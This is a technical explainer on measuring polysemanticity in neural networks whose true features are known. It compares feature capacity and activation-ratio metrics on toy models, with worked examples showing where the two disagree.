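# Measuring polysemanticity when the true features are known: the metrics, what they assume, and where they disagree

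## Features, ground truth and input mappings

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the data, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to two types of animal face and to the bodies of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this example and traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper. Neuroscientists usually call the same behavior in brain cells "mixed selectivity".

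Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a network compute. Polysemantic neurons make this harder because when one fires, any of several properties could have caused it. Nobody has a list of these properties for a large language model, so researchers judge polysemanticity from indirect signs. In a synthetic task, the experimenter wrote the data and knows every property in it, so they can measure polysemanticity directly. Several metrics do this, but they can give opposite results for the same neuron. Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions on which the formulas are based.

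### Neurons, features and coefficients

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total to get its activation. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture makes special, typically by applying an activation function to each one separately. Without such a function, one could apply any invertible linear map to a layer's coordinates and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing the model's output, so it would be pointless to ask whether a single coordinate represents only one feature.

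A feature is a property of the data, such as "red" or "square", that one expects the model to represent. Elhage and colleagues struggled to find a satisfactory general definition, and considered three working definitions without committing to any. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, list terms that other fields use for much the same thing, including "sources", "factors of variation", "latent variables" and "concepts". Synthetic data remove most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a feature. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines features that are independent random variables and do not interact in the process generating the data.

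A feature coefficient measures how strong a feature is in one example, and it is zero when the feature is absent. For the features red, square and triangle, a picture of a fully red square has the coefficients (1, 1, 0).

*Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis by Plettscher at the University of Hagen, uses these shapes to show a benefit and a drawback of mixing features. Suppose one neuron fires for triangles and for red, and another fires for squares and for red. If only the first neuron fires, the picture contains a triangle and nothing red. If both fire, the picture contains either something red or both a triangle and a square, and the two activations are not enough to tell which. The two neurons carry some information about three features, but with an ambiguity that two monosemantic neurons would not have.

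### Polysemanticity without superposition

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Polysemanticity is a fact about single neurons, while superposition is a fact about how many features a layer holds and how their directions lie. (The direction of a feature is the list of amounts by which it changes each coordinate of the layer.)

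The smallest case of superposition has one dimension and two features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two features, each either 0 or 1, in the single number h = f1 − f2. Reading the first back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) recovers both exactly unless both are present, in which case they cancel. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95 percent for p = 0.05. A linear readout recovers at most half, so sharing the dimension is worthwhile when the features are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

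Once a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron must carry at least two of them. The reverse inference fails, and a rotation is enough to show it. Take two features and two neurons, each feature on its own neuron, and turn the feature directions by 45 degrees. Before any activation function, the neurons now hold

- h1 = (f1 − f2)/√2
- h2 = (f1 + f2)/√2

Both neurons depend on both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and f1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 recovers the first feature exactly. The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires overlapping directions as well as recoverable values, so this layer does not meet it. Any metric that uses only the angles between feature directions gives the same value before and after the rotation, even though both neurons have gone from pure to mixed.

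Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features. At a high learning rate, nearly every feature ended up with its own neuron. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, but the loss was the same. However, the input was compressed, with all 512 features encoded in only 64 numbers.

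Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe another way polysemanticity can arise by chance. Random starting weights sometimes make one neuron the best early match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both links. Two given features share the same best match among m neurons with probability 1/m, so n features produce on average n(n − 1)/(2m) such pairs. For 256 features and 1,024 neurons, that is about 32 pairs at the start, even though there are four neurons per feature. Training separates only some of these pairs.

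Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) explains that features at right angles can still leave neurons polysemantic, but then blurs the distinction by using "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposition" for brevity.

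### Ground truth and the input mapping

To measure mixing directly, one needs more than a list of features. Plettscher gathers what belongs to the problem itself under the name ground truth:

- the features;
- a feature mapping, which fixes how some features depend on others;
- an output mapping, which assigns the correct output to each combination of feature coefficients, together with the set of possible outputs.

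The thesis illustrates this with handwritten digits. The brightness of each pixel is a feature, and so is a circle at a certain place, which depends on the pixels composing it. A list of features is complete if every possible example has a unique combination of coefficients and no feature is a linear combination of the others. The pixels alone form a complete list, and larger shapes can form others. Plettscher's ground truth combines all the complete lists and omits a feature only if it is a rescaled or shifted copy of another.

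Because the list of features is so inclusive, a neuron that responds to a circle and to the pixels in it responds to many listed features, even though they are related. Counting the listed features a neuron responds to therefore gives the number of unrelated features only if the experimenter has made the features independent, or at least takes the feature mapping into account.

The input mapping is the function that turns feature coefficients into the input the network receives. Plettscher excludes it from the ground truth, treating it as a mere "perception" of the features. For example, a sharp scan and a blurred scan of the same handwritten 7 differ only in their input mapping and have the same features and correct answer.

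The separation is sensible, but every measurement needs the input mapping. If m(f) is the input for the coefficients f, and n(x) is the neuron's activation for the input x, then the neuron's response to the features is n(m(f)). Changing m can turn a neuron from pure to mixed even if the weights stay the same. Polysemanticity with respect to known features is therefore a property of the network and the input mapping together.

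Klindt and colleagues describe the same chain for natural data, in which features produce an image and the image produces neural activity. The first step is nonlinear, since adding a picture of an elephant to a picture of a pink ball pixel by pixel gives a blurry blend rather than a scene with both objects. The two steps combined can still be approximately linear. In a trained vision network, the activity for the elephant picture plus the activity for the ball picture approximated the activity for a picture containing both. This held across ten such examples, but not in the raw pixels. But for natural data, both the true features and the function that makes images from them are unknown.

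### How the features reach the network

The metrics come from experiments with different input mappings. The simplest mapping is the identity, where each feature has its own input coordinate and the network receives the feature coefficients directly. Elhage and colleagues made their synthetic data this way, setting each coordinate to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawing it at random between 0 and 1. Scherlis and colleagues also assume this mapping. A first-layer weight on input i is then a weight on feature i, so the weight matrix shows how the first layer mixes features.

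Language data contain more features than a model has input dimensions. To get closer to this, Jermyn and colleagues multiplied the 512 coefficients by a fixed random matrix and gave the network the resulting 64 numbers. A typical example had about eight features present. Plettscher also compresses the features, in one case from 32 features to 10 inputs, using a small trained network as the input mapping.

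Compression changes what a pure neuron can be. Suppose three features arrive as two inputs, x1 = f1 + f3 and x2 = f2 + f3. A neuron with weights w1 and w2 computes, before its activation function,

w1·f1 + w2·f2 + (w1 + w2)·f3.

For any choice of weights, this sum contains either no features or at least two. For example, a neuron that copies x1 depends on only one input but mixes f1 with f3.

The effect is much larger at realistic ratios. If any 64 columns of Jermyn and colleagues' random matrix are linearly independent, as random columns almost surely are, a neuron can give zero weight to at most 63 of the 512 features, so at least 449 enter its sum. Most of their weights can be small, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU sets small totals to zero. A neuron can therefore fire for a single feature even though hundreds enter its sum, and the monosemantic neurons that Jermyn and colleagues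 found did have moderately negative biases.

With natural data, the features are labels that people attach to examples, and nobody can write down the input mapping. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most strongly activated neurons for more than one labelled class. For GPT-2 on film reviews with two classes, the top 30 percent of neurons for each class overlapped by more than 60 percent. That figure is hard to interpret because two random selections of 30 percent would share 30 percent of their members on average, and a neuron that is active on film reviews in general will land in both groups even if it represents only that one feature.

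Labels can also mislead when a word has several meanings. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about money and rivers appears to mix finance with geography, but it may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this shared word form as a confound that earlier work had not examined.

Board games are an intermediate case. The rules of chess determine where each piece stands after a series of moves, but a network trained on move transcripts receives text and may not use the properties on the researcher's list.

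### The example network and two meanings of "represents"

A very small network is enough to show where the metrics part ways. It has three features, f1, f2 and f3, and its input mapping is the identity, so the input is simply (f1, f2, f3). It has two neurons and no biases:

- neuron A = ReLU(f1 + f2)
- neuron B = ReLU(f3 − f2)

The weight matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Four inputs show how the neurons behave.

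| Features present at strength 1 | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 | 1 | 0 |
| f3 | 0 | 1 |
| f2 and f3 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron A fires for both f1 and f2, so everyone would call it polysemantic. Neurons A and B also have the same activations when only f1 is present as when only f2 is present, so a later layer that reads only these two neurons cannot distinguish the two features.

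Of the three features, only f3 activates neuron B when present alone, but adding f2 to an input that contains f3 switches B off. Whether B represents one feature or two depends on the meaning of "represents", and Plettscher gives two possible definitions. Under the first, a neuron represents a feature if it activates significantly when the feature is present, so B represents only f3. Under the second, a neuron represents a feature if the feature's presence significantly changes the activation in either direction, so B represents both f2 and f3.

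Plettscher adopts the version based on influence and makes it exact with a derivative, the rate at which the activation changes as one coefficient changes. A neuron represents feature i if

|∂n(m(f))/∂fi| > θ

for a chosen threshold θ > 0 and for some vector of coefficients f. The word "some" does real work here. When f2 is the only feature present, B is off, and a slightly larger f2 changes nothing, so the derivative is zero. When f3 alone is present, the derivative with respect to f2 is −1. One such point suffices, and B represents f2 for any threshold below 1.

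The activation version suits someone who wants to know what a firing neuron indicates, while someone who wants to predict the neuron on every input needs the influence version. The activation version matches how people usually inspect neurons, by looking at what makes them fire, and f3 is always present when B fires. But a person who described B as "the f3 neuron" would wrongly expect it to fire for f2 and f3 together. The influence version accounts for this effect of f2. Its weakness appears with compressed inputs, where subtraction is often what makes a neuron selective. In the earlier case with two inputs, a neuron computing ReLU(x1 − x2) equals ReLU(f1 − f2), so f3 has no effect on it and, of the three features alone, only f1 makes it fire. The influence version still counts this neuron as mixed because it subtracts f2.

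### The neuron-by-feature matrix

Almost every metric begins by filling a table with one row per neuron and one column per feature, each entry giving the strength of the tie between that neuron and that feature. With the identity as input mapping, the weights supply one such matrix directly. For the example network it is

| | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

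Other metrics fill the table with activations for chosen inputs, gradients like the derivative above, or statistics such as how well the neuron's activation predicts the feature. A second step then condenses the table into a score. Each row shows how many features one neuron responds to, and each column shows how many neurons respond to one feature. These are different properties, because a feature can be spread over ten neurons without any polysemanticity if those neurons respond to nothing else.

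*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes this two-step construction, estimating a matrix and then summarizing it, for a family of disentanglement scores, which test whether a network represents the underlying factors of its data separately. It found that the summary largely determines which property a score measures, but that estimating the matrix differently also changed the ranking of the trained models, even when the summary stayed the same.

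How a metric handles negative weights can determine whether it counts a neuron as polysemantic. Setting the negative entries of the weight matrix to zero turns B's row into (0, 0, 1), the row of a pure neuron, whereas taking absolute values turns it into (0, 1, 1). These two treatments correspond to the two meanings of "represents".

The rows need not be neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of a first network as a sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, it takes an activation vector x and computes

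- z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b_dec

where σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of z active, often through a penalty on their size. Each entry of z belongs to one hidden unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, and each latent has its own learned direction, a row of W_dec. Researchers use SAEs in the hope that the latents will be monosemantic where the original neurons are not. To test that hope, Mencattini and colleagues generate activations as sums of known feature directions and fill a matrix with latents as rows and true features as columns. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between a learned direction and a true one, and a latent whose row has sizable entries in several columns is itself polysemantic.

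## Feature capacity: the share of a dimension each feature gets

Each feature's column in the neuron-by-feature matrix lists its weight in each neuron, so the column gives the feature's direction in the layer. Two features interfere when their directions overlap, because reading the layer along one direction also picks up the other feature. In 2022, two groups quantified this overlap as the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself.

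### The formula and its limits

Let w_i be the column of feature i. Elhage and colleagues call the number feature dimensionality and define it as

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i and ŵ_i is the same column rescaled to length 1. Scherlis and colleagues call it capacity and write

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

Both sums run over all features, including i itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ‖w_i‖² shows that the two are the same quantity:

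D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j ‖w_i‖² (ŵ_i · w_j)²
= (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)² = C_i

The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents feature i. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of every feature onto the direction of feature i, so it grows with the number of features that share that direction. If k features have identical columns, the denominator is k times the numerator and each feature gets 1/k of a dimension.

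The denominator includes the numerator as its term for j = i, and the other terms cannot be negative. Capacity is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 only if w_i is at right angles to every other column. For a column of zeros, the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0. A very short column usually has a capacity near 0 too, but if it is at right angles to all the others, its capacity is 1 however weak the feature is.

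Capacity also measures how well a linear projection recovers a feature. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and someone estimates feature i by projecting the layer's values (before any activation function) onto w_i. Scherlis and colleagues show that the squared correlation between this estimate and the true feature equals C_i. In the earlier case of a single dimension holding f1 − f2, each feature has capacity 1/2, and a linear readout can recover half of its variance. A ReLU readout recovers far more when the features are rare, so a capacity of 1/2 does not mean that half of the feature is lost.

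The capacities in a layer with m neurons cannot add up to more than m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let W be the matrix with columns w_i, let F = WWᵀ, and let F⁺ be the inverse of F (or its pseudoinverse, if F has no inverse). Then

- C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / (w_iᵀ F w_i)
- ℓ_i = w_iᵀ F⁺ w_i

where ℓ_i is the squared correlation that the best linear estimate of feature i achieves. The best estimate is at least as good as the projection onto w_i, so C_i ≤ ℓ_i, which also follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The ℓ_i add up to the rank of W, the number of independent directions among its columns, and the rank is at most m. Scherlis and colleagues offer ℓ_i as an alternative definition of capacity, under which almost every layer uses up its dimensions completely.

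### The example network

The example network has neurons A = ReLU(f1 + f2) and B = ReLU(f3 − f2), so the columns of its weight matrix are w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (1, −1) and w3 = (0, 1). The table lists their dot products and the resulting capacities.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/(1 + 1 + 0) = 1/2 |
| w2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4/(1 + 4 + 1) = 2/3 |
| w3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1/(0 + 1 + 1) = 1/2 |

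The capacities add up to 5/3, less than the 2 available dimensions, because the columns are spread unevenly over the plane. The alternative definition corrects for this and gives each feature 2/3.

Feature f2 has the largest capacity, although a later layer cannot distinguish it from f1 when only one of them is present. Before the ReLU, f1 alone gives the totals (1, 0) and f2 alone gives (1, −1). The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, making the outputs identical, but capacity depends only on the weights and does not reflect this. Squaring the products also removes their signs, so overlap with f2 lowers the capacities of f1 and f3 equally, although f2 switches A on and B off. Capacity is calculated for each feature, so it does not provide a score for either neuron.

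### What the 2022 toy models found

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list x of feature coefficients into fewer numbers and then recover it:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimized the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. In the main experiment on capacity, 400 equally important and equally rare features shared 30 dimensions. As the researchers varied how rare the features were, the capacities clustered at a few simple fractions. Each cluster corresponded to a geometric arrangement of feature directions, in which each feature's capacity was the number of dimensions divided by the number of features sharing them.

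| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Features the network had not learned formed another cluster at 0. Antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions (as in f1 − f2), dominated over a wide range of sparsity. During training, individual features' capacities jumped from one fraction to another as the loss suddenly dropped.

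Scherlis and colleagues proved that if a layer's capacities add up to the maximum, its features fall into groups whose subspaces are at right angles to each other, and the directions within each group are evenly spread, forming what mathematicians call a tight frame. If p features of equal length share d dimensions in this way, each has capacity d/p. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) still describes capacity and feature dimensionality as separate measures, with a tight frame optimizing the first and a combination of several optimizing the second. The measures are identical, so the single frame is the case with one group.

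Ivanov and colleagues found that trained toy models come close to the maximum total, which is the number of hidden dimensions, across 3,200 runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. However, reaching the maximum does not by itself require simple fractions. Scherlis and colleagues also proved that a layer can divide its dimensions among the features in any proportions, as long as no feature gets more than one dimension. The fractions come from the small groups of features that this particular model learns, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to that model.

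The toy model of Scherlis and colleagues performs a computation instead of recovering its input. The correct output is Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output adds up these squares and a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k, which is here the average of x_i⁴ and is large for features that are usually zero. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

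(k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum penalizes giving a feature the wrong weight, and the second penalizes overlap. For rare features k is large, so the first sum matters more and overlap is comparatively cheap. Minimizing the error for k > 3 gives

C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The threshold λ is the number that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance is at least λ, nothing if its importance is at most 2λ/(k − 1), and a share if it lies in between.

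For example, suppose each feature is present 10 percent of the time and, when present, takes a value drawn uniformly from an interval centered on zero. Then k = 18. Features with importance below about 0.12λ get no capacity, and a feature with importance λ/2 gets 0.43 of a dimension. If the features are present at least 60 percent of the time, k is at most 3 and sharing dimensions never helps, so the most important features get one dimension each and the others get none.

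The compression model of Elhage and colleagues follows this pattern only roughly. With two features and one dimension, their network also ignored the second feature, split the dimension between the two, or gave it to the second feature alone, depending on importance and sparsity. But when Scherlis and colleagues trained the compression model on six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share a dimension with others even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any of them. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

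A feature can also end up with no capacity even when it is as important as the others. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the compression model on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with about 50 present at a time. In narrow layers, some features had columns close to zero while others were well represented. Above a critical width, every feature had a substantial column. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to be represented in narrow layers and took up more space.

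### Full capacity in mixed neurons

None of these results shows whether a single neuron is pure, and capacity cannot detect this. Adding a ReLU to the pair of neurons rotated by 45 degrees earlier gives:

- neuron P = ReLU((f1 − f2)/√2)
- neuron Q = ReLU((f1 + f2)/√2)

The column of f1 is (1/√2, 1/√2) and the column of f2 is (−1/√2, 1/√2). Both have length 1 and their dot product is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, so both features have capacity 1. Yet Q fires when either feature is active by itself, so it is polysemantic under any definition. Only f1 makes P fire, but f2 lowers P's activation, so P is mixed under the influence version of "represents".

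Capacity depends only on the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, so it measures how much features overlap, not how pure neurons are. Scherlis and colleagues acknowledge that rotation doesn't change capacity. They describe rotated features as another cause of polysemanticity and leave them out of their study.

The ReLU causes a further problem here. If f2 is present alone at strength 1, P is 0 and Q is about 0.71. The activations are the same if both features are present at strength 1/2, so a later layer cannot distinguish these two inputs, even though each feature supposedly has a whole dimension to itself.

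A capacity below 1 proves that some neuron's weights mix features, because two columns can have a nonzero product only if at least one neuron has a nonzero weight on both features. When capacity is 1, neurons may or may not mix features.

Even a low capacity does not determine how many features a neuron mixes. Suppose six features share three neurons. They could form three antipodal pairs, one per neuron, so that each neuron mixes two features, or they could lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of a regular icosahedron. Every feature has capacity 1/2 in both arrangements, but in the second, with the icosahedron in its usual position, each neuron has nonzero weights on four features. Scherlis and colleagues make the general point that small groups of features allow a choice of axes in which each neuron mixes only a few features, while large groups force neurons to mix many.

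### Layers without special neurons

There is a good reply to the rotation objection when a layer has no special axes. The hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' compression model has no activation function. If O is a rotation and OW replaces W, then

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW

and the network gives the same output as before for every input. A metric that changed under this rotation would give different scores to networks that behave identically. The same reasoning applies to word embeddings and to the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its result. For these layers, overlap between features is the right thing to measure.

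The reply also applies to the model of Scherlis and colleagues, although each of its neurons has an activation function. The model's output is the sum of the squares of its neurons' weighted sums. This equals the squared length of Wx, which a rotation doesn't change.

It does not cover P and Q. Rotating their weights by 45 degrees could give the neurons ReLU(f1) and ReLU(f2), which have different outputs for inputs that P and Q map to the same outputs. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, they judged the neurons by the rows of W. They drew each neuron's weights as a stacked bar and called the neuron polysemantic if it stored more than one feature. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and selected the best. As the features became rarer, the neurons in the selected networks went from pure to mixed, and some networks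 had both kinds. Capacities alone could not have shown this, because they do not identify which neurons are mixed.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a single layer, with each feature entering linearly through its own input coordinate.

Plettscher points out that one can meet the first assumption by treating the input mapping as the network's first layer, so that the network's inputs are the features themselves. If the matrix M turns feature coefficients into inputs, capacity is then computed from the columns of WM instead of W. Suppose three features reach the network as x1 = f1 + f3 and x2 = f2 + f3, and W is the identity matrix. The columns of W give each input a capacity of 1, as if no features overlapped. The columns of WM are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which give the three features capacities of 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3.

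This fix works only if the input mapping is linear. If the mapping contains ReLUs, the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present, so no single column describes it. Plettscher's own "total feature dimensionality" uses gradients instead and is a different quantity despite its name.

Capacity is calculated from the weights, so it also doesn't account for which features occur together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together were at right angles where there was room, while features that never occurred together were more likely to overlap. This overlap does little harm because the features are never present at the same time, but it lowers capacity as much as the same overlap between features that do occur together.

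The formula is even harder to apply to deeper layers, because the columns of their weight matrices correspond to neurons in the layer below, not to features. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, applied it to each layer of ordinary networks, although they note that there is no standard way to do so. They trained a network with four layers of 2,000 neurons on functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. With 20,000 training examples, the first layer gave most inputs a capacity near zero and a few inputs much more, as one would hope. The pattern disappeared in deeper layers, and rescaling the network's output could also strongly alter the distribution. Göring and colleagues consider capacity useful for measuring superposition but inconclusive about the quality of the learned features, because one usually does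 not know which inputs matter. A synthetic task removes that obstacle only for the first layer.

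## The activation ratio: switching on one feature at a time

Capacity is computed from the weights, so it is hard to apply beyond the first layer, and it doesn't score individual neurons. Jermyn and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring activations. They presented each feature alone at full strength, recorded how strongly each neuron fired, and calculated the fraction of the neuron's total response that came from the feature that activated it most.

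### From activations to a score

Let F_j be the list of coefficients with feature j at 1 and every other feature at 0. Let h_i(F_j) be the activation of neuron i when the network receives the corresponding input. The activation ratio of neuron i is

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j)))

A neuron that responds to only one feature has a ratio of 1, and a neuron that responds equally to k features has a ratio of 1/k. Jermyn and colleagues call the ratio a "rough measure" of monosemanticity.

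The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero when a neuron is silent for every feature. Such a neuron gets a ratio of 0, and δ is too small to affect the others noticeably. The max(0, ·) in the sum matters for activation functions such as GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output is slightly negative when its input is negative. The numerator has no max(0, ·), so if the input to GeLU is −1 for every feature, the neuron's activations are about −0.16 and its ratio is about −1.6 billion. This is harmless when counting the neurons above a threshold, but it would dominate an average.

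For the example network, the calculation takes three inputs.

| | f1 alone | f2 alone | f3 alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A = ReLU(f1 + f2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neuron B = ReLU(f3 − f2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron B gets a perfect score even though f2 can switch it off. B's activation is 0 when f2 is on alone, the same as when f1 is on alone, although f1 has no effect on B. The ratio therefore follows the activation version of "represents". Plettscher, who prefers the influence version, uses gradients instead.

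The ratio detects the mixing that capacity missed in the rotated pair of neurons, but only in one of them. Neuron Q = ReLU((f1 + f2)/√2) scores 1/2. Its partner P = ReLU((f1 − f2)/√2) scores 1, for the same reason B does.

One task in the 2022 study required a change to the formula. The network had to output the absolute value of each feature, and the features could be negative. A neuron computing ReLU(−f1) is useful for this task but outputs zero when f1 = 1, so Jermyn and colleagues replaced h_i(F_j) with h_i(F_j) + h_i(−F_j). The change also makes some inhibition visible. Neuron B fires when f2 = −1, so its modified ratio is 1/2. The modified formula makes sense only if negative coefficients occur in the data.

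### An effective number of features

Plettscher proposes basing a measure of polysemanticity on the reciprocal of the ratio, 1/r. If we ignore δ, 1/r is the sum of the neuron's responses divided by the largest one. It equals k if the neuron responds equally to k features, so one can read it as an effective number of features.

Ecologists use the same quantity to measure the diversity of species. *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, which applies these measures to immune cells, gives the general formula

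D_α = (Σ_j p_j^α)^(1/(1−α))

where p_j is the share of species j. At α = 0, the formula simply counts the species present. Higher values of α give more weight to common species, and as α goes to infinity, D_α approaches 1 divided by the largest share. If p_j is instead the share of a neuron's total response that comes from feature j, this limit is 1/r.

If a neuron's activations for three features are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the plain count is 3, the formula gives about 2.7 at α = 2, and 1/r is 2. The reciprocal 1/r never exceeds the number of features that make the neuron fire, and it can be far smaller. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias and its weights on 512 features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. It fires for about 256 features, but 1/r is only about 67 because the responses differ in size.

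Very different neurons can also have the same effective number. A neuron that responds equally to two features has 1/r = 2, but so does a neuron that responds mainly to one feature, at strength 1, and weakly to 100 others, at strength 0.01 each.

### Equal loss with different neurons

The main experiment in 2022 used the task described earlier, in which 1,024 neurons had to recover 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, from 64 numbers. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if its ratio exceeded 0.999, meaning that all other features together supplied less than 0.1 percent of its response. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary, but the ratios in one of their networks spiked sharply at 1, so many of its neurons would pass almost any strict threshold.

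Among the networks that reached the same loss at different learning rates, the one with the highest rate had one monosemantic neuron for each of 503 features and two for each of five others. The remaining four features had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. Of the 1,024 neurons, 513 passed the threshold, and lowering it to 0.9 would have given every feature at least one neuron.

The second neuron for a feature had a different function from the first. In a similar network, a monosemantic neuron stayed inactive until its feature reached a strength of about 0.4, because a weaker signal was likely to be interference from other features. A single ReLU can bend the output only once, and that bend suppressed weak signals. A second neuron added another bend at about 0.8, which let the output follow strong features more closely.

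The researchers used negative biases to produce monosemantic neurons deliberately. They started the biases near −1, so that no neuron fired at first. A small decay term then moved the biases toward zero until training could begin, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training. This method produced many monosemantic neurons even at low learning rates, with comparable loss.

Each of these networks still had 65 highly polysemantic neurons with positive biases. Networks with 32 and 128 input dimensions had 33 and 130 of them, respectively. Jermyn and colleagues found that such neurons perform a simple function as a group, slightly raising each feature's output in proportion to its strength. A neuron with a low ratio is hard to interpret alone, but the group may still be easy to understand.

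Loss sometimes differed between more and less monosemantic networks, even in these toy models. On the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. On the main task, starting with negative biases slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and lowered it in wider ones. When examples contained about 128 features on average, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, says it is still unsettled whether designers should encourage monosemanticity, because later studies report conflicting effects on performance.

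To check the ratio, Jermyn and colleagues plotted every neuron's activation on each of the 512 single-feature inputs and sorted the neurons by ratio. Many neurons near the top fired for just one feature, while those near the bottom could fire for a large fraction of them. The plot supports the ratio as a summary of these activations, but it can't show whether single-feature inputs are the right ones to test, because it uses the same inputs as the ratio.

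One network contained neurons with large negative biases that appeared to be unused. In a separate check, the researchers tested these neurons with several features present, rather than just one, and confirmed that they still rarely fired.

### The conjunction neuron

Without that extra test, the activation ratio could make a working neuron look unused. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1.5) outputs 0 when f1 or f2 is present alone at strength 1, because the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5. When both are present, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron fires. Its activation ratio is still 0/10⁻¹⁰ = 0, the same as for a neuron that never fires.

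Whether this neuron is polysemantic depends on the list of features, and a ratio of 0 doesn't support either answer. The neuron is mixed if the list contains only f1, f2 and f3, because it depends on two of them. If the list also contains "f1 and f2 together", the neuron represents exactly that feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) takes the second view. It describes the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) as monosemantic, where the output is 1 if two binary inputs are both 1 and 0 otherwise.

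An entire layer can have this problem. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that makes the conjunction of every pair of binary features available to a linear readout. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on a small random subset of the features, so it fires only if at least two of them are present. The average activation of the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether both are present. Other features can make some of these neurons fire, but the average is close to the correct answer if few features are present at once. A feature presented alone brings a neuron's total to at most 0, so every neuron in the layer has a ratio of 0, even though a linear readout can recover the conjunction of every pair.

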